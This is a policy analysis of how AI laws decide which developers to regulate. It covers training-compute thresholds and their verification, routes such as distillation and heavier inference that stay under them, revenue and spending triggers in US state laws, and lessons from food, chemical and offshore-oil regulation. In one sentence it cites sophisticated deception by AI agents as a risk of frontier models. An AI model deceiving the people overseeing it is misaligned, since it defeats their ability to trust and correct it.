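The choice of what to count matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by making many attempts at a task and learning from the ones that score well. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, because the program searched through possible continuations, while learning from that move took only about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.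 Erben and colleagues would count both, since the moves were useful only for training that version of the program. The Commission's general rule, to include all compute that contributed to a model's abilities, leads to the same result.

Failed runs seem to add little to a model's compute total. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that long training runs routinely crash and restart from a saved copy, and they ask whether the developer should count the repeated work twice. The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention repeated work. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures about every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only about 1 percent, far inside the 30 percent margin.

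Training-compute thresholds are harder to apply to models that keep learning after release. If a model updates its weights as people use it and the law counts all of that computation, any popular model will eventually cross any threshold. If the law counts none of it, a developer could release a model early and do much of the training afterwards. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts only computation before deployment, but the European Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model's life and tells the provider to keep monitoring the total. This works for occasional updates but gives little guidance for a model that learns from every conversation.

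Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens if a covered model discovers a more efficient way to train, and the developer uses it to build a successor below the threshold. It is unclear whether the successor would also be covered, and the case has become less hypothetical since they wrote. The Commission excludes research compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If an AI agent ran the experiments and applied the lesson itself, a developer could read that phrase either way.

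### Who checks the number

So far regulators have mostly relied on the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that none had set up an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or detect an unreported run. The Commission has some of the means to check. Its scientific panel includes specialists in measuring compute, and the Act (as hosted by Eduverse) lets it prescribe calculation methods so that companies' documentation is comparable and verifiable. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

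The simplest check is to compare the declared compute with the developer's chip count and training time. If the developer with 30,000 chips trained for 90 days and declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its utilisation would be 3.4 percent, when 20 percent is already poor. The developer might reply that the chips were mostly doing other work, and an official would then want to see the records. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar check, looking more closely at models that perform much better than their declared compute would predict.

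Cloud companies already log how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how the machines are connected, because they need the data for billing. Ansari considers these records usable today. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud records don't cover companies that own their data centres, and a customer can spread a run over several providers, none of which sees the total. Erben and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether the AI Act authorises the Commission to demand cloud records.

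Electricity meters would help find undeclared clusters. If each chip in the example draws 1.2 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment (an assumption), the cluster uses about 860,000 kilowatt-hours a day, some 240 times the daily average for training the 2022 language model BLOOM. That much use would be hard to hide, but meter readings would not show whether the machines were training a model, running one for customers or simulating the climate.

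A counter on the chip would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. Until then, regulators will depend mostly on paperwork, cloud companies and whistleblowers.

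### How closely compute tracks ability

Even a well-verified compute figure is useful only if it predicts what the model can do. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models from the research group Epoch AI, in which larger training runs clearly produce better predictions of the next token, the task on which language models first train. For tasks that people care about, they conclude that compute correlates weakly with average scores over many tests and does not reliably predict performance on any single test. This is a problem for a safety rule, since finding software vulnerabilities and designing a pathogen are both specific tasks.

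Training compute is only loosely tied to capability, largely because small amounts of compute after pre-training can improve a model considerably. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent on a standard set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original compute. Developers of Tülu, a 405-billion-parameter model, raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2 with a technique that teaches a model to prefer better answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, one eighty-thousandth of the model's training compute. Such gains have limits. Small models that do well on mathematics after special training still lack the flexibility of large ones, so the later techniques seem to depend on extensive pre-training.

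Caputo worries that pre-training is no longer scaling as it once did. By early 2025, several leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their largest pre-training runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good text. One estimate puts the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens, compared with the roughly 15 trillion that leading models were using. Other researchers disagreed that pre-training had hit a wall. Caputo's argument does not depend on who is right, because developers have found other ways to improve their models.

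### Ways to stay under a line

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on earlier work by other researchers to list four routes to frontier abilities that stay below a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model it has already trained, or use far more compute on inference. Distillation is another route. How well each route works depends heavily on how the regulator counts compute.

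Fine-tuning and expanding a model do little to keep it under the EU threshold if the same company does all the training, because the Commission adds up the compute from every stage. They help more when a company starts from someone else's open-weight model, because of the one-third rule. When a developer reuses components, the total depends on how their compute is counted. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, adding them up gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, which gives 10^25, because they argue that the combination is not ten times as capable. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one, but they know of no evidence that anyone does so on a significant scale.

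Distillation lowers a model's counted compute by even more. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with a trillion active parameters using 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, then has it write a trillion tokens of private training text. Writing the text involves only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 10^23. Under the Commission's method, the student's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, because the teacher's own training does not count. The student will probably be weaker than the teacher, but it may be much stronger than other models with the same compute. A developer that instead bought the text through another company's paid service could not measure the 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because the other company ran the hardware.

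Heavier inference, by contrast, needs no extra training. Ansari gives the example of a model that needs 10^26 FLOP of training to solve a task in one pass but might need only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts. Those numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured a hundredfold saving of that kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a real case on a smaller scale. OpenAI's o3-mini, a compact model designed to work through problems at length, matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, and they think its training is unlikely to have passed 10^26 FLOP.

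None of the threshold regimes that Ansari examined places obligations on inference. Adjusting the threshold is unlikely to close this gap easily, because inference compute is not a fixed property of a model. The same model can run for a second on one person's question and for a day on another's, and the second person may be a customer the developer has never met. A law could count the most inference compute that a developer offers to any user, but open-weight models have no such limit.

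Like distillation, most of these routes start from a model somebody has already trained at great expense, so they help developers catch up with the leaders more than overtake them. A regulator can tolerate this if the main goal is early warning of new dangers, but it is a serious problem if the goal is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

A threshold's meaning would change as compute got cheaper, even if no developer tried to avoid it. At 40 percent utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 22 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's A100, 7 million on the H100 and 3 million on the newer B200. Newer chips cost more per hour, so the cost of a run falls more slowly than its chip time, but at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour the H100 run costs only about $21 million. Better methods also reduce the compute needed. DeepSeek trained its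 V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Developers have tended to use these savings for larger training runs. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, if a threshold were raised tenfold, the largest runs would be as far above it as before in about a year and a half.

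The number of models covered by compute thresholds is rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26, with the number of new models above each threshold growing every year. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models, and possibly 126 more, at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

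That is more than the EU's rules were built for. The Commission has approved a code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance, and the people who drafted its safety chapter said publicly that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. One company may have several covered models, so there may be more models than providers, but 36 officials cannot closely examine a hundred of either.

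Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. DeepSeek showed that a developer could reach high performance with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to cover models at a given level of ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons contrasted this with the Commission's wish to reduce regulatory burdens, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, with a review twice a year, because they think the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted it raised, to ease the burden on their own companies. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold for the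 year. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to a change.

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but developers would find it harder to plan around. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and the 90-day run in the example, at 9.3 × 10^25, would be covered. If a competitor then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and an identical 90-day run the next week would not be covered, although the model it produced would be just as dangerous. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which the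 company may prefer to keep secret.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and defend the threshold only as the first filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind. Its main advantage is that regulators hear about a model early. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company will know one to three weeks before the main pre-training run begins that the model will cross a threshold. Officials won't learn much about the risk from a notification that early, so the study recommends further reports when training ends and when the model is final. But the early notice gives the regulator some months to prepare its evaluators.

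Compute thresholds also place the regulatory burden on companies that can bear it, since a university group or a small start-up seldom has $20 million for one training run. Caputo expects the link between compute and ability to weaken, but thinks any replacement should preserve this advantage, as well as compute's visibility to outsiders, who can track large purchases of chips and energy. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers as companies, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better than compute as a trigger.

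The EU's threshold comes close to the filter its defenders describe, because officials can exempt a model above it that poses no systemic risk and designate a model below it that does. Designating a model is harder than exempting one. A provider above the threshold has good reason to argue for an exemption, but a developer below it has no duty to tell the Commission that its model might pose a systemic risk, so officials have to learn of it from the scientific panel, a competitor, a whistleblower or the news.

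## Revenue and spending thresholds

Under a compute threshold, officials learn about dangerous models one at a time and may never learn about those below the threshold. A rule could instead cover a large developer as a company, so that it is already under supervision when it trains its next model. Such a rule needs a measure of company size, and legislators have tried both revenue and spending on AI.

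### The case for covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for this approach. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as companies but regulates medicines product by product, and they attribute the difference to how the products change. A drug takes years to develop, and its manufacturer can hardly make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. A bank changes its products constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe one risky. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep altering their systems, attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them, and safety depends on continuous monitoring.

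The list of frontier companies also changes more slowly than their models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten in the United States, few enough for a legislator without technical training to follow. The companies' size is less stable. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months, so a dollar threshold can also go out of date.

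Some dangers do not come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a training method and build a powerful model, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Other dangers come from several models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable AI agent that lacks sensitive knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. A rule that applies model by model might not cover the weaker one, even though the two could be dangerous when combined.

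It is also hard to define a new model, because developers fine-tune, combine and repackage existing models all the time. If a law requires a safety report for every new model, a strict definition produces paperwork for every small adjustment, and a loose one misses changes that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or running, and report between those intervals on any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability. Legal duties would then not depend on where one model ends and the next begins, although someone would still have to decide which gains are substantial.

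Most of these points support company-wide duties, which a compute threshold could trigger just as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. Their specific reasons for a size trigger are the problems with counting compute and the slower turnover of companies.

### Measuring size by spending

One illustrative trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the rule would cover a new company with a budget that large from its first year. A legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a test of model size.

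A regulator would find AI research spending harder to check than total revenue. Listed companies usually publish one figure for all their research, so a company would have to separate work on general models from ordinary product engineering, and one near the threshold would have a reason to classify its researchers as product staff. Reported spending also depends on accounting choices. If a developer spends $300 million on salaries and $900 million on chips in one year but spreads the cost of the chips over five years, its accounts show $480 million for that year, 40% of what it paid out.

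*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House, deals with this by counting money paid or incurred, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The bill combines the 10^26 FLOP threshold with a size test. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a company would count as a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the floor.

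### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois apply a revenue test only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, while large ones must also adopt and follow a safety framework, among other duties. The New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

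Because the compute test comes first, the revenue test can only shorten the list of companies with heavy duties. That will be useful if the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows as forecast. But a company with $50 billion in revenue and a hundred capable models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would have no duties under any of the three laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it if it spent enough on research.

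The revenue does not have to come from AI. A carmaker with $40 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one model above the compute threshold, while a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing would not. The laboratory would still have the lighter duties, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty for smaller developers that neglect them.

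The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the new text has no distillation clause. The amendment made New York's law more consistent with California's, but it removed a spending test that could have covered a laboratory with no sales and a clause aimed at one of the cheapest ways to build a strong model.

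The table compares the texts of the three acts. The California text comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. The New York text comes from the New York State Senate, and the Illinois text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 |
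| Affiliates' revenue | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Companies acting in concert | No provision | Count as one person | Count as one person |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited institutions in the state | No exemption |
| Ownership statement from large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| First official recommendations for updating the law | By January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

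### Splitting a company

A developer near a size threshold could try to stay below it by setting up several companies and dividing its money among them. Three firms that each spend $500 million are all below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in other fields, and they list four legal tools for addressing it.

Veil piercing lets a court ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners, usually because the owners have abused it. In substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies. Courts use both remedies only in exceptional cases, often after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor way to tell a developer in advance whether a rule covers it. Labour law's integrated enterprise test is broader and considers whether nominally separate firms share management, operations,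 ownership and control over staff. Banking regulators test for common control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a 25 percent stake in any class of a bank's voting shares is enough for control, and the Federal Reserve can find control at lower levels.

The three state laws apply the revenue threshold to the combined revenue of the developer and anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it, even through intermediaries. If three sister companies have $200 million in revenue each, any of them that trains a frontier model is a large frontier developer.

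The affiliate test does not apply to compute, however. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. California defines a frontier developer by the compute that the "person" has used or intends to use, and neither company has reached 10^26 alone. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group acting in concert, so the two companies would probably count as one developer there. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the three sets of thresholds "materially identical". That is right about the numbers, but California would have to persuade a court to treat the two companies as one.

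None of the acts specifies how large a stake amounts to control. If a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owned 30 percent of a start-up with $20 million in sales, the banking test would treat them as affiliates, making the start-up a large frontier developer. Under the 50 percent test in the suspended export rule, the start-up would not be one. Cloud and chip companies hold large minority stakes in several AI developers, so disputes over such stakes seem more likely than sham subsidiaries.

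New York and Illinois will collect some of the facts needed to settle such disputes. A privately held large developer must name every owner of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of at least 50 percent. But only companies that consider themselves large will file. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of $500 million. Both states will publish the names of companies that have filed, so a competitor or journalist could notice if one is missing.

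Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. This is persuasive for companies that split up only on paper to stay under a threshold. At $3 per chip per hour, $1 billion rents about 38,000 chips for a year, and a group that needs that many can't easily pass for a collection of small start-ups.

### Firms that stop short of a threshold

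Companies can also avoid a size threshold by staying below it or by underreporting their size. Many French labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees. In a 2016 study, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more French firms just below that size than just above it, and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Some of those firms may have underreported their headcount. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later found that the concentration of firms just below 50 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in self-declared headcounts.

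After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US regulators repeatedly postponed one of its main requirements, an outside audit of internal financial controls, for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman reported in 2009 that companies below this threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, all of which helped them stay below it.

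Frontier developers have less reason to limit their sales under the current state laws than they would if crossing the revenue threshold meant needing a licence or waiting months to release a model. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and a safety framework costs little next to $500 million in sales, so few companies would give up rapid growth to avoid these costs. Shifting revenue is easier than forgoing it. A developer heading for $510 million in December could postpone some invoices, and one that sells through a cloud platform might be able to report only its share of each sale. None of the three acts defines gross revenue.

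### Silicon Valley Bank

A company can grow faster than the rules for its size take effect, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Until 2018, US banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter federal standards. Congress then raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve to decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed chose lighter requirements for most of them. Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

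The Fed's own review found that, because of long transition periods, the bank would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. It also estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, three months before it failed. The review blamed both the bank's managers and the supervisors who saw problems but acted slowly, so a lower threshold might not have saved it. Still, the government protected every deposit because it considered the collapse a danger to the financial system, although the bank had never reached the size at which the strictest standards applied automatically.

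The state AI laws have a similar delay because they use the preceding year's revenue. A developer with $300 million in revenue in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would have only the lighter duties throughout 2028, and Illinois would then give it another 90 days to hire an auditor. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid most of this lag by using planned spending.

Thresholds can also rise over time. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive was among the bankers who lobbied Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act would authorise a federal under secretary to increase its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. A power to lower them would matter more if dangerous models became cheap to build.

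### Small developers with strong models

The main objection to size triggers, which the California expert report illustrated with DeepSeek, is that small companies can build consequential models.

DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests in January 2025. The underlying model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the state threshold. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding research, earlier experiments and chip purchases. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. DeepSeek was therefore larger than its reputation suggested, but its spending could easily have stayed below $1 billion a year. The state laws would not have covered it, whatever its revenue,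 because V3 fell below their compute threshold. Had it passed the compute test, they would probably have added the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, because Liang Wenfeng controls both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer a more general version of the objection, in which dangerous abilities spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They argue that a rule for the largest developers would then be insufficient but still necessary, because the most advanced models would pose distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. If a manageable number of firms built the dangerous models, a second size-based rule could cover them. Otherwise, governments might restrict the use or possession of powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty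 and might fail without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure resilient.

This reply does not address smaller companies close to the frontier, such as DeepSeek. A spending trigger would leave them unsupervised, even though their models may carry the same new risks as the leaders' models. The reply therefore depends on the claim that companies with very large budgets will develop new abilities first. This has mostly been true so far. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 showed how well a model could do if it reasoned at length before answering. A spending trigger would thus let regulators see a new danger at the leading firms before it reached smaller ones, though perhaps by only a few months. The claim will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, since a small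 company could then do work that now takes a large staff.

California's legislature found in its act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation. A few months' warning would not be enough time to pass a law and put it into effect. Illinois, for example, enacted its law in July 2026, and the main duties begin eighteen months later.

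Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds for audits, one for general ability and others for particular areas of risk, and meeting any one would be enough to require an audit. Adding such thresholds to a spending trigger would cover a company with thirty employees if its model could help design a pathogen. Regulators would again have to measure dangerous abilities directly, but only at companies that spend too little to meet the spending trigger.

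## What other industries show about regulating internal practices

Compute, revenue and spending thresholds determine which developers a rule covers, but not what those developers must do. Long before AI, regulators of food, chemicals and offshore oil had to decide what to require of firms that knew their own hazards better than officials did. Some responded with rules about how firms manage risk, and their experience is the main evidence on whether such rules work.

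### Prescribe, measure or require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three points at which a government can intervene in a firm's work. Technology-based regulation specifies the equipment or steps the firm must use. Performance-based regulation sets a result the firm must achieve or avoid and lets it choose the method. Management-based regulation requires the firm to analyse and plan for its own risks, and usually to follow the plan and document it. A fourth option is liability, under which the firm pays if harm occurs.

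| Type of rule | Meat plant | AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology-based | Pass every carcass through a steam cabinet | Keep model weights on computers with no internet connection |
| Performance-based | No more than a set share of samples may contain *Salmonella* | The model must refuse 99 percent of a fixed list of dangerous requests |
| Management-based | Find the hazards, choose controls, monitor them and keep records | Find the severe risks, choose safeguards, test them and keep records |
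| Liability | Compensate poisoned customers | Compensate people whom the model harms |

An inspector can easily check for a steam cabinet, but a rule requiring one may not suit every plant and gives firms no reason to look for something better. A performance standard avoids both problems as long as the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to make most sense where neither of the others works well, which happens when results are hard to measure and firms differ widely or their technology keeps changing.

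Meat processing meets both conditions. US inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, but this does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they take time, and a plant sometimes has to ship meat before the results arrive. Contamination can also vary within a single batch, so a few clean samples do not show that the rest is clean. And the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees producers of everything from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza, whose production processes have few steps in common.

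People often call management-based rules "performance-based" because both kinds of rule leave firms some freedom. The US pipeline regulator calls its own rules performance-based, although they require a management programme and set no limit on leaks or explosions. A company could comply fully with such a rule and still have a serious accident.

### The cycle in a meat plant

In 1996 the USDA began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant that makes cooked beef patties, for example, first charts every stage from the delivery of raw beef to the loading dock and lists what could go wrong at each one, such as bacteria in the beef or metal fragments from the grinder. Next it identifies the critical control points, the stages where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one, because heat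 kills bacteria. For each critical control point, the plant sets a critical limit, say 71°C at the centre of a patty, and decides how and how often to check it, say by testing one patty every half hour.

The plan also has to cover what happens when a check fails. If the reading at 2:30 is 66°C, workers hold back the patties cooked since the last good reading at 2:00. They find out why the oven ran cool, repair it, confirm it is back at the right temperature and take steps to stop the fault recurring. They record all of this, and the plant periodically evaluates whether the whole plan is working.

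Each meat plant chooses the control points and limits in its safety plan. American inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it and the records, take samples and watch the work. The USDA also added limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so plants had to meet a performance standard as well as follow their plans. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they measured contamination that might have been on the meat when it reached the plant.

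Chemical plants follow a similar cycle. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule on process safety management in 1992. A firm that handles large amounts of dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process and rank them by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect. It then writes procedures for normal operation and emergencies, updates them when the process changes, certifies them every year and arranges a compliance audit every three years.

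Some laws require much less. Massachusetts makes large users of toxic chemicals write a plan for using less of them, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but the firm does not have to carry it out. The state expects firms to find savings they had never looked for and to act on them out of self-interest. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

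### Why a firm might plan badly

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain when planning alone is enough. A firm first decides whether to study its risks, then decides whether to act once it knows the results. Suppose a study has a 10 percent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million and a 90 percent chance of revealing nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000. The firm will pay for a study that costs $80,000, but it will pay for one that costs $150,000 only if the regulator threatens an expected penalty of more than $50,000. If inspectors catch one offender in twenty, the fine must exceed $1 million.

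Forcing firms to act on what they find changes the first decision. Add a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a hazard to the public that the regulator would make the firm fix for $2 million. The expected value of studying is now:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm would now refuse the study even if it were free. A rule that requires firms to carry out their plans, but not to make them, can therefore discourage planning. Even when the law requires both, a firm has reason to leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if they are expensive to fix. Often only the firm's own experts could have identified those hazards, and that expertise was the reason for giving the firm the job.

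A frontier developer has the same incentive when it tests whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, because a worrying result could delay a release worth far more than $2 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to triggers based on danger therefore applies to obligations too, since a developer that is already covered still has a reason not to test thoroughly. The regulator needs to be able to judge whether the developer tested seriously, as well as whether it responded to the results.

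### What planning rules have achieved

The best statistical evidence comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time in states with and without these rules. Plants under the planning rules reduced their total toxic releases, measured in pounds, by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, changing production so that it creates less pollution in the first place.

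Comparing how plants changed over time, not just how clean they were, accounts for lasting differences between states, such as more heavy industry. It cannot completely rule out that the 14 states were also becoming stricter in other ways. The choice of comparison group also matters. Massachusetts credits its planning law with part of a 41 percent fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions, but many New England states without such laws also did better than the national average.

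Plants report their own releases, which also makes the effects of planning rules harder to measure. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an economics paper on pollution-prevention plans, argues that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. A plant that starts measuring properly may report more pollution even as its actual pollution falls. Bennear therefore also examined whether plants under the planning rules reported fewer chemicals, which could make them look cleaner without polluting less.

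The food evidence is encouraging but weaker. After the USDA introduced HACCP, *Salmonella* in the meat and poultry it sampled fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven major foodborne infections fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Neither figure has a comparison group, and the USDA introduced *Salmonella* limits along with the HACCP plans, so we can't tell from these figures how much the plans contributed. A later study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett found fewer foodborne illnesses after a similar rule for juice producers.

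For chemical plants, Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40 percent decline in damage claims between 1987 and 1997. OSHA adopted its rule in 1992, halfway through that period. They acknowledge that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

Plants often failed to follow the planning rules. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 the problem was an incomplete hazard analysis, the first step in the planning cycle. Three years after a similar rule for seafood took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. Yet *Salmonella* rates had fallen over roughly the same period. Perhaps an incomplete analysis was enough to make managers fix the obvious problems, or perhaps the *Salmonella* limits caused most of the decline.

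Firms may also find any benefit hard to sustain, according to research cited in the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies. Managers solve the easy problems first, and after that the annual plan can become a paperwork exercise. Offshore oil workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for extensive documentation that has little to do with what people actually do.

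### Rare disasters

A Transportation Research Board committee studied pipelines and offshore oil, where the main worry is a rare disaster and there are no everyday illnesses to count. It wrote in part for regulators who had to explain their choices after accidents. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. Weeks earlier, President Obama had said that technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer, and incident statistics had shown little sign of trouble. US regulators responded by adding a requirement that offshore operators run safety management systems.

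The case for such a requirement rests partly on sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex systems suffer small failures all the time, and that disasters happen when several combine in a way nobody foresaw. A regulator can write a rule for each valve and alarm but cannot list every way their failures could combine. Only someone who knows how a particular rig operates has much chance of spotting a dangerous combination.

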